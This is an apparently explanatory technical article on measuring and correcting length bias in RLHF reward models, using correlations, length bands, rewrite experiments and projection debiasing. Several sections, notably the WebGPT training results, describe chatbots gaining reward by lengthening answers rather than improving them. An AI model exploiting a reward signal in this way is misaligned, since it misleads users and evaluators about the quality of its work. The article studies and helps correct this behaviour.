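With the lengths reversed, the lawyers chose the answer written to the lower standard more often than not. The researchers split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ for everything else. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

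$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7% gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves $Q$ = 7.0. Length is thus associated with about 66% of the excellent answer's original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The model predicts that the excellent answer would win 57% of the time if both answers were equally long. With only twelve lawyers, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for $L$ and 0.7 to 13.2 points for $Q$.

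The researchers warn that this split doesn't separate length bias from real quality. The longer replacement may contain more useful analysis than the answer it replaced, and writing to a word target may change its quality in other ways. The equations treat $Q$ as constant, so any such change is counted in $L$. Suppose the extra words improved the weaker answers enough to take 10 points off $Q$. The direct effect of length would then be 8.3 points instead of 13.3, or 41% of the original advantage instead of 66%. If the word target instead made the new answers ramble, 13.3 would be too low.

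Two other findings suggest that the lawyers did respond to length itself. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest, where the gaps exceeded 960 words. If they had been weighing the additional analysis, a much longer answer should probably have had a clearer advantage. The researchers suggest that the lawyers may have reacted more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. The lawyers also took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, although the median length gap was almost 600 words. The researchers say that a habit of favouring the longer answer may partly explain this speed.

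## Testing a trained reward model by observation

The simplest way to check what a trained reward model learned from its preference labels is to score a set of responses and see how the scores vary with length. This does not require access to the model's internals or rewriting the responses.

### Correlation among responses to one prompt

To measure length correlation, a researcher samples several responses to one prompt, scores each with the reward model, and calculates the correlation between score and length. Averaging these correlations over many prompts gives a single figure between −1 and 1.

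The responses need to share a prompt because Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so the difference between a recipe's score and a joke's score may mean nothing. If recipes are long and happen to score low, the correlation across all responses could be negative even though the longer of two recipes always scores higher. Shen and colleagues plotted score against length for 4,000 responses scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's data, and saw a strong correlation. Their plot doesn't separate the prompts, so differences between prompts may have contributed to the correlation.

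Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, starting from a language model with seven billion parameters. They scored eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt. The average correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. A linear fit on length accounts for about half the variation in scores at a correlation of 0.72 ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$) and about 30% at 0.55.

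These figures don't show how much length itself affects the score. In the earlier invented example, the ideal reward model ignored length, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.6 with length.

### Comparison within length bands

A correlation also reduces the relationship between length and reward to one number. Averaging the scores within narrow bands of length shows the shape of that relationship. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25-token bands, and also fitted a flexible curve to the scores. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. After that the curve was much flatter, and in some cases fell slightly. The same reward model could therefore show a strong correlation on short responses and almost none on long ones.

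Length bands can also show how a chatbot earned a higher reward during training. Suppose training raises the average reward by 0.8 points, but responses of any given length score only 0.1 points higher than before. The other 0.7 points come from writing responses in longer bands, which already scored higher. Singhal and colleagues call the within-band part the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

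$\bar{r}_b$ is the average reward in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number of responses in that band, and $N$ is the total number of responses. The paper used 20-token bands and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Dataset | Average length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain within bands | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
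| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from writing longer responses. But on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the responses before and after training overlapped little in length, so few length bands had enough of both to compare well. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with triple the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT responses shorter. The shares of the improvement not due to length were then 15%, 57% and 19%. They suggest that Stack Exchange's share is high partly because its responses started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

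The name "non-length" slightly overstates what the method can separate from length. If a chatbot learns to add a missing step, its response moves into a longer length band, and the calculation attributes the resulting reward to length.

### Accuracy when the shorter response won

Researchers can also split labelled test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, then measure the reward model's accuracy on each group. A model that always scored the longer response higher would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

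Zhao and colleagues tested two reward models trained on 30,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. People had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs.

| Reward model's starting point | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When people preferred the shorter response, the Gemma-based model agreed with them slightly less than half the time. This is weaker evidence of length bias than it looks, because noisy labels can produce the same pattern in a reward model that ignores length.

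Suppose the better response is the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs, and raters choose the better response 70% of the time.

| | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer (70 pairs) | 49 | 21 |
| Better response is shorter (30 pairs) | 9 | 21 |
| All pairs | 58 | 42 |

A reward model that always identifies the better response agrees with the raters on 70% of all pairs. It agrees on 49 of the 58 pairs in which they chose the longer response (84%), but on only 21 of the other 42 (50%). This model has no length bias, yet its overall accuracy matches the Qwen-based model's and its gap between the two groups is wider. The gap arises because the raters were wrong more often when they chose the shorter response.

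A wide gap is therefore a reason to investigate further. The comparison is more informative when two reward models are tested on the same pairs, or when the labels come from a reliable standard, such as checked answers to math problems.

### Measuring what the score adds to length

Conditional usable information also works for a trained reward model if the score gap between the two responses, $g = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, replaces the text. Nobody seems to have published this test for reward models, so the procedure below extends Hewitt and colleagues' measure and is not an established method.

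1. Take labelled pairs that the reward model didn't see in training, and put the responses in random order.
2. Score both responses, then calculate the score gap $g$ and the length difference $L$, both as A minus B.
3. On half of the pairs, fit one curve that predicts the label from $L$ and another that predicts it from $L$ and $g$.
4. Measure the log loss of both curves on the other half, and subtract.

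A simple choice for the second curve is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(bL + cg)}}$$

where fitting chooses $b$ and $c$. No neural network needs training, so the test takes minutes once the scores exist.

In the invented dataset used earlier to explain the measure, predicting from length alone gave a loss of 0.940 bits, and a language model given both the text and the length reached 0.880 bits. Suppose two reward models, P and Q, score the same test pairs.

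| Inputs to the curve | Loss with P's scores (bits) | Loss with Q's scores (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Length and score gap | 0.937 | 0.890 |
| Information added by the score | 0.003 | 0.050 |

The language model extracted 0.060 bits of information about people's choices from the text beyond what length provides. Q's scores provide 0.050 of those bits and P's provide almost none, so P's scores add little to a word count for predicting people's choices. The 0.060 bits aren't a strict upper limit, because a better reward model might extract more from the text.

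The length-only curve has to be flexible enough to capture how length affects people's choices. If reward rises steeply up to 100 tokens and then levels off, as Zhao and colleagues found, and people's choices follow the same pattern, a curve that uses only the length difference will miss it. The score gap will then appear to add information even if the reward model's score depends only on token count. Including the two lengths separately in both curves, and letting their effects be nonlinear, reduces this problem. As a control, each score can be replaced with the average score for responses of that length. The gap between these averages should add no information beyond length.

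A reward model can have a length bias even if adding its score gap to the curve greatly improves the predictions. Suppose its score is a perfect measure of substance plus 0.01 points per word. The curve also has the length, so it can subtract the points for length, and the score gap then adds as much information as substance would by itself. A chatbot trained on those scores would still learn to write more, because nothing subtracts those points during its training.

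The fitted value of $b$ helps to detect whether the reward model scores long responses too high. If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.002 per word, people choose a response that is 100 words longer less often than the scores predict, and its score is 0.2 points too high. If the longer response leads by 0.5 points, its predicted chance of being chosen is 62% before correcting for length and 57% after. This test compares the scores with the raters' choices, so $b$ would be zero for a reward model that exactly copied the raters' own taste for long responses.

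Singhal and colleagues' published accuracies give a rough lower limit on what their reward models learned beyond length. On RLCD, the reward model predicted 80% of labels correctly, so its scores provide at least 0.278 bits of information about the label. Knowing which response is longer provides 0.050 bits. By the chain rule, the scores therefore add at least 0.228 bits to that knowledge. The same calculation gives 0.092 bits on Stack Exchange, where accuracy was 70%, and 0.029 bits on WebGPT, where it was 61.5%. It assumes that longer responses win as often in the test data as in the data used for the length figures, and some of the added information may come from the size of the length difference. Still, even reward models with strong length correlations had apparently learned something else.

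### Training a chatbot on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{T} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $T$ and falls as answers get shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A simulated panel of 12 annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

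| Model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the reward models, and a two-point difference is within sampling error for 500 prompts. So a higher win rate is weak evidence that training with a reward model improved the substance of a chatbot's answers.

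But the judges didn't go by length alone. On WebGPT, the model trained only on length wrote just 18 tokens more than the starting model's 100, yet it did better than the longest of eight answers, which averaged 141. Training must have changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect the penalty for drifting from the starting model is responsible, since repetitive filler would incur a large penalty and more descriptive writing a smaller one. Without that penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and won only 53% of the time.

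Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from growing longer while keeping the learned reward. They strengthened the drift penalty, subtracted points for length, rescaled the rewards, and discarded long outputs. Some runs failed to improve the reward. In every run that did improve it, answers still became longer than the starting model's and won less than half the time against those from standard training. They concluded that the main source of the problem was the reward model, not the reinforcement learning algorithm.

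### Changing the reward model's training data

Balancing the preference pairs by length is an obvious remedy. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens and dropped pairs until, for example, the preferred response was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. Length alone was then almost useless for predicting the label.

They also tried two other changes. One was to train only on pairs where an earlier reward model had low confidence, which kept about half the data. The other was to add mismatched pairs, in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled as better than a preferred response to a different prompt.

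| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack Exchange: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to a coin flip. Adding mismatched pairs (last row) halved the correlation and slightly raised accuracy, so much of the original correlation of 0.72 was unnecessary for predicting the labels. This suggests that the WebGPT labels contain useful information besides length.

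The Stack Exchange results are the clearest evidence that a reward model can learn something useful without relying on length. A chatbot trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, fewer than the starting model's 203. Its answers won 57% of the time against those of a chatbot from standard training, which averaged 257 tokens. On RLCD, the chatbot trained with the balanced reward model won only 44% of the time.

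The correlation of 0.62 that remained on RLCD is harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues read it as a sign that length bias is difficult to remove. But the balanced reward model still predicted 73.1% of the labels, far more than length could explain in balanced data. It may have learned to recognise helpful content, which tends to appear in longer responses.

### Why reward models learn length so readily

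To see where the correlation comes from, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs over several passes through the training data. For each pair, they averaged the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score over every pass after the first. For most pairs the average stayed close to zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. Among the few pairs with large gaps, the preferred response was usually the longer one if the model scored it higher, and the shorter one if the model scored it lower.

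Their explanation is that a few easy pairs dominate the learning. Most pairs are hard to predict and don't push the model consistently in any direction, while the easy ones keep pushing it towards length. WebGPT, which had the smallest share of reward gain beyond length, showed this pattern most strongly. But their experiment with low-confidence pairs, which left out the easy ones, only partly fits the explanation. The correlation fell considerably on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT.

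Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a mathematical account that doesn't depend on easy pairs. They study DPO for a simple model that adds up weighted features of a response, which makes the training loss the same as for a Bradley-Terry reward model of that form. Let $q$ be the quality gap in a pair and $d$ the length gap, both measured as winner minus loser. With one feature for each, and while score gaps remain small, their solution reduces to

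$$\text{weight on length} \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d] - \mathbb{E}[qd]\,\mathbb{E}[q]$$

The average length gap, $\mathbb{E}[d]$, affects the model from the first training step, when every pair has equal weight and the model therefore moves towards whatever winners have more of on average. The model can also put weight on length through $\mathbb{E}[qd]$, which reflects how length and quality vary together across pairs. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, because weight that belongs to quality ends up on length. More data of the same kind leaves these averages unchanged, so it doesn't remove the weight on length.

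The formula also explains why balancing may not produce a neutral model. Balancing makes $\mathbb{E}[d]$ zero but leaves the other term. If longer winners tend to win by a larger margin of quality, the weight on length becomes negative, and the model penalises longer responses. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack Exchange after balancing would fit this. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes a different way to cancel the average gap in style and acknowledges that leakage remains with that method too.

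However, the two terms cancel if raters choose by quality alone, as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, and the model can measure quality perfectly. Length then adds no information, so it gets no weight, even if winners are longer on average. In practice, raters may like length for its own sake, and a reward model can measure length much more easily than quality.

The second problem alone can make a reward model favour length over correctness. In the invented set of 100 pairs from the beginning, raters always chose the correct response, which was the longer one in 80 pairs. Suppose a reward model can tell which response is correct only 75% of the time, regardless of which is longer. To minimise its log loss, it should give the longer response $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ points and the response that seems correct $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. It would therefore score the longer response higher even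 when the shorter one seems correct.

This reward model scores the longer response higher in all 100 pairs, although the raters never considered length. An accuracy split would not distinguish it from a word counter. The information test would, because the score gap is larger when length and apparent correctness agree, which adds 0.12 bits of information beyond length. If the model could identify the correct response 85% of the time, correctness would add 1.73 points and outweigh length.

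Moya and colleagues tested their theory on a language model that compared invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to its training data, 74% when the correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. In a separate simulation with small neural networks, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% regardless of the amount of training data. Neither experiment involved response length or real human preferences, so they support the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in an ordinary reward model.

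### Newer reward models

Published correlations for newer reward models are lower. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.34 between reward and length on preference pairs for a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs. *PIKA* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset with five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.31, and it chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, versus 20% expected by chance. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

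These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.55 to 0.72. The *PIKA* correlation pools all prompts, and its responses averaged about 1,300 tokens, well above the lengths at which Zhao and colleagues saw reward rise steeply. Nobody seems to have published within-prompt correlations for old and new reward models scoring the same responses.

Fein and colleagues compared older and newer models on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. A language model had rewritten solutions to be at least two to three times longer.

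| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is concise | Accuracy when the correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model did much better when the correct solution was verbose, while all four newer ones did better when it was concise. The labels depend on correctness, so rater mistakes can't explain the gaps. The newer models may have learned that good mathematical solutions are short, which may not be true for other kinds of questions.

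Training a chatbot with a newer reward model also doesn't always make its answers longer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to train a four-billion-parameter language model, without penalizing drift from the starting model. On AlpacaEval, the starting model's median answer had 668 tokens. Training on chat prompts raised this to 729, and training on mathematics prompts lowered it to 400. Replacing the reward model with a simple answer checker gave a similarly short median of 434 to 440 tokens, so the choice of prompts probably explains most of the reduction.

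Most of the improvement after training on chat prompts also remained after a statistical correction for length. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 26.5% to 79.4%, or to 77.0% after controlling for length and formatting. On AlpacaEval, the trained model won 68.8% of comparisons, or 61.2% after controlling for length, compared with 4.3% for the starting model under the same control. An AI judge decided all of these comparisons, and the corrections, like Arena's, can also remove credit for useful detail.

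## Changing length while holding content fixed

A researcher can measure the length effect directly by making a version of a response that is longer or shorter but has the same content, scoring both, and calculating the difference in reward.

### Treatment effects and observed differences

Statisticians call the average of this gap over many responses an average treatment effect (ATE). Let $W$ be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the long and short versions of the same response to prompt $X$. Then

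$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. The easy substitute, often called the naive estimate, compares the average reward of the long responses with that of the short ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W = 0]$$

The naive estimate and the treatment effect can differ widely. In the invented set of 100 pairs from the beginning, 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones are correct. An ideal reward model that gives one point for a correct answer and ignores length has a naive estimate of 0.6 points and a treatment effect of zero. For the word counter, both figures are 1.386.

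### Rewriting twice

A language model can rewrite an answer at a different length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter and change nothing else. But GPT-4o also corrects typos, tidies the formatting and shifts the tone, and a reward model may give higher scores for those changes too.

One example explains why it feels good to shake your arms and legs after stretching. The original is a slightly ungrammatical answer from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. GPT-4o lengthened it, mostly with padding such as "engaging in an action that helps to ease", and then shortened the longer version.

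| Version | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 0.113 |
| Lengthened | 117 | 0.127 |
| Lengthened, then shortened | 56 | 0.138 |

Comparing the original with the lengthened version suggests that extra length adds 0.013 points, while comparing GPT-4o's own long and short versions suggests that it subtracts 0.011. GPT-4o wrote both texts in the second comparison, so its tidier prose no longer counts as an effect of length.

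RATE does this for every response: rewrite it to the opposite length, rewrite the result back, and compare the two rewrites without using the original. Let $L$ be the length effect and $s$ the value of the side effects that come with rewriting. For a short original, one rewrite gives

$$\underbrace{(\text{original} + L + s)}_{\text{lengthened}} - \text{original} = L + s$$

while two rewrites give

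$$\underbrace{(\text{original} + L + s)}_{\text{lengthened}} - \underbrace{(\text{original} + s)}_{\text{lengthened, then shortened}} = L$$

For a long original, a single rewrite gives $L - s$ instead. These errors might cancel across a dataset, but only if tidying has the same effect on long originals as on short ones.

Reber and colleagues prove that the two-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it shortens an answer as when it lengthens one. Second, the side effects must add the same amount to the reward whatever the length, so a corrected typo must raise the reward as much in a long answer as in a short one.

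The appendix lists eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four short and four long, with the reward model ArmoRM's rewards for all three versions of each. These examples are enough to work through the method by hand.

| Estimate of the length effect | Short originals | Long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: long originals minus short ones | – | – | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
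| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The last figure has a standard error of 0.003, so these eight answers can't distinguish the length effect from zero.

### Checks with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how much beginning with a vowel affects a film review's reward, an effect that should be about zero. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the vowel's effect at −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, puts it at zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, but RATE's stayed close to zero.

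Their other test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Length shouldn't affect whether a review counts as positive. The researchers selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation increased. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but became negative, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

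The true effect was zero in both tests, so a method that shrank every effect towards zero would also have passed. In a third test, on helpfulness, the true effect was positive but its size was unknown, so the test could show that RATE's estimate was stable but not that it was large enough.

With real reward models, the naive estimate of the length effect was much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

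### How much of length bias is an artefact?

Their evidence supports a narrower claim because the experiments cover a few reward models from around 2024. The South Korean company NCSOFT built one of these models specifically to reduce several biases, including length bias. Its improvement over an earlier model, FsfairX, was smaller when estimated with RATE than with the naive method. A small length effect in these models is weak evidence about the older models that made length bias well known.

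RATE also treats length as binary, and the instruction doesn't specify how much longer an answer should become. If a reward model rewards extra length only up to about 100 tokens, an average over answers of all lengths won't show that cutoff.

The second rewrite may also fail to undo the first. One of the eight ELI5 answers lists the advantages of solid-state drives, beginning with "Smaller form factors available". After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened the answer, this item still contained some of the added detail, that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. If this happens often, RATE compares a detailed answer with a slightly less detailed one, and its estimate is too small. All four short originals scored higher after both rewrites, by 0.025 on average, which could be due to better prose, leftover detail or both.

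The label "longer" also doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. A reward model might add half a point for useful detail and deduct half a point for padding. If GPT-4o lengthens half the answers with detail and half with padding, the average effect of length is zero, even though the reward model responds strongly to both.

This last possibility helps to reconcile RATE with the training results of Singhal and colleagues, who saw rewards rise as answers grew, in one case to more than twice their original length. A chatbot in training learns whichever kinds of lengthening raise its reward, rather than lengthening answers the way GPT-4o does on average. If detail is rewarded and padding isn't, answers will still grow, though the average effect of GPT-4o's rewrites may be small. But those training results contradict the stronger claim that length bias is an artefact in reward models generally.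 Tests that hold the evaluation data fixed and change only the length of an answer also find large effects in some models, as the mathematics experiment below shows.

### Ten reward models and three kinds of answer

Hu and colleagues gave ten reward models the concise, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 answers from their experiments on judges. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. FsfairX, which Reber and colleagues also tested, gave the concise answers an average score of −1.40, the ordinary ones 1.83 and the detailed ones 2.68.

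Hu and colleagues take this as evidence of length bias, but the detailed answers also contain more information, because GPT-4 wrote each set from scratch. Their human judges also preferred detailed answers to concise ones. A reward model would produce the same ranking whether it scored answers only on information or only on word count.

In nine of the ten models, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. This could be due to the reward models mainly penalizing missing information, but it could also be due to the concise answers being much shorter than the other two kinds. The tripled answers from the experiments on GPT-4 as a judge would have made a better test, but the comparison of reward models did not include them.

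### School mathematics, where correctness is known

School mathematics problems are a good place to look for length bias because a correct solution stays correct when it gets wordier. Fein and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average length to 477 words.

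The incorrect solution stays the same whether the correct one is concise or verbose, so the accuracy gaps described earlier come from rewriting the correct solution. The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% accuracy with verbose correct solutions reflects a bias toward long solutions, not mathematical skill. The test doesn't include verbose versions of the incorrect solution, but DeBERTa would presumably have favored those too.

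AllenAI-Llama-8B instead lost 25 points. So in at least a quarter of the problems, it scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one but the verbose version below it. Rewarding length would have had the opposite effect, so this model must be penalising something about the verbose rewrites.

Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution only once, so their result doesn't separate the effect of length, the most obvious cause of the penalty, from the effect of rewriting. A small model that triples the length of a proof-like text may introduce errors in the working or write worse prose. Shortening the verbose solutions again and scoring them would show how much of the penalty comes from the rewriting.

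They also tried to remove the effect from inside the reward models. Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise ones, and subtracted. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that separates verbose from concise. They then subtracted whatever part of a response's representation lay along it:

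$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the final score is a weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, this operation changes the score by $-(\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{p})$. The sign of $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{p}$ depends on whether the model rewards or penalizes verbosity, so the same operation can correct either bias.

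| Reward model | Verbose minus concise accuracy, before (points) | After | Accuracy on concise solutions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 49.5% → 45.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 79.3% → 78.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 84.9% → 84.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 81.2% → 81.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 75.2% → 75.3% |

The gap nearly closed for DeBERTa and shrank a lot for three of the newer models, with little change in accuracy on concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B barely improved, so a single direction apparently doesn't capture its bias against verbose solutions.

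Fein and colleagues then measured the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of prompt. Here even the newer models gave longer responses higher scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had penalised verbose solutions most, had a rank correlation of 0.37, and removing the length direction raised it to 0.44. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the model favours length and that the correction made matters worse. (DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07.)

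Both results can be true of the same model. Longer responses in the benchmark may be better, and the penalty for verbosity may be limited to mathematics. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts. When the researchers scored 64 responses to each of 512 everyday prompts, the correlation within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

### Adding human judgments

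Most prompts lack the clear standard of correctness that math problems have, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgments as the standard in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They applied RATE's double rewriting to answers to 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, and three people judged each pair of rewrites. The models they tested preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time.

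With only 100 questions, that figure has a standard error of about five points, so the preference is modest and not very certain. Whether it counts as bias depends on what people chose, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model disagrees with the majority of the three judges. If a model and the majority each prefer the verbose version in 60 of 100 pairs, their overall rates match, but they could still disagree on as many as 80 pairs.

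Their sample rewrite shows how hard it is to lengthen an answer without changing its content. The short answer has ten words and lists improved cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of exercise. The verbose one has 41 words and adds a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, a mention of resistance training and the name of the stress hormone cortisol. A reader might reasonably prefer the verbose answer for its advice or reject it for phrases like "muscular fortification", and neither choice would be based on length.

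### Looking for reversed preferences

Another approach tests whether changing a response's length reverses a reward model's choice. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to lengthen or shorten responses by paraphrasing, changing the format, or adding or cutting filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences. Each new version was roughly as long as the response it competed with. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the new comparisons reversed the original choice.

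By this rule, 47% of 49,861 pairs were biased. Kim and colleagues had kept only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so this figure isn't an estimate for preference data in general. A reversal also doesn't show how large the length effect is. If two responses score within 0.1 points of each other, a rewrite that shifts one score by 0.2 for any reason can change the winner. The paper calls the scoring model OpenLLaMA-3B, the name of the base language model it uses elsewhere. If that model wasn't trained on preferences, a reversal rate near one half would be unsurprising.

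### Checking a set of rewrites

These tests depend on the rewrites, so it makes sense to check them before scoring anything. The most important check is whether each rewrite makes the same claims as the original. Someone who doesn't know which version is the original can list the claims in both and mark any that are missing, new or changed.

An automatic filter is a weaker substitute. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pairs with the same meaning, but they took its training labels from the instructions they had given GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a fact when told to preserve the meaning, they still labelled the pair as having the same meaning. The classifier passed more than 99% of the rewrites meant to preserve content, which is weak evidence that the rewrites did so.

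To tell padding from detail, a researcher can make two longer versions of each response, equal in length. One adds only filler and repetition, and the other adds useful information.

| Reward for the padded version | Reward for the detailed version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | The reward model pays for length |
| Stays the same | Rises | It pays for detail |
| Falls | Rises | It pays for detail and penalises padding |
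| Falls | Falls equally | It penalises length |

Researchers should also rewrite in both directions and report the results separately. Padding a concise response and trimming a wordy one should give length effects of similar size. If trimming has a much larger effect, the rewriter may be cutting facts along with the filler. A rewrite of the same length as the original also helps, since any change in reward must then come from the rewriting. Recording word counts lets researchers report the effect per 100 words and check that "short" rewrites are in fact short.

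A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a length effect of zero. Kim and colleagues' design guards against mistaking this for success by including pairs of equal length in which one response has lost necessary details or contains a wrong fact. In one example, a singer's fourth studio album becomes his fifth, and a good reward model should prefer the original.

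## Judging whether a correction removed length bias or useful signal

Correcting a reward model for length also tests what it had learned. If its scores still predict people's choices after length is removed, the model must have learned something besides length from the labels. The Stack Exchange chatbot that Singhal and colleagues trained with length-balanced data is evidence of this kind. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the correction may have removed either the reward for padding or the reward for useful detail that makes a response longer.

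### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

Many corrections are designed to bring the correlation between reward and length to zero, which is right only if longer responses are no better on average. Suppose a perfect reward model, one that ignores length, scores 100 pairs of responses, each with one response of 150 words and one of 50.

| How the longer response differs | Pairs | Its lead before correction | Its lead after correction |
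|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a needed warning | 40 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Includes a useful tip | 40 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Contains a small error | 20 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

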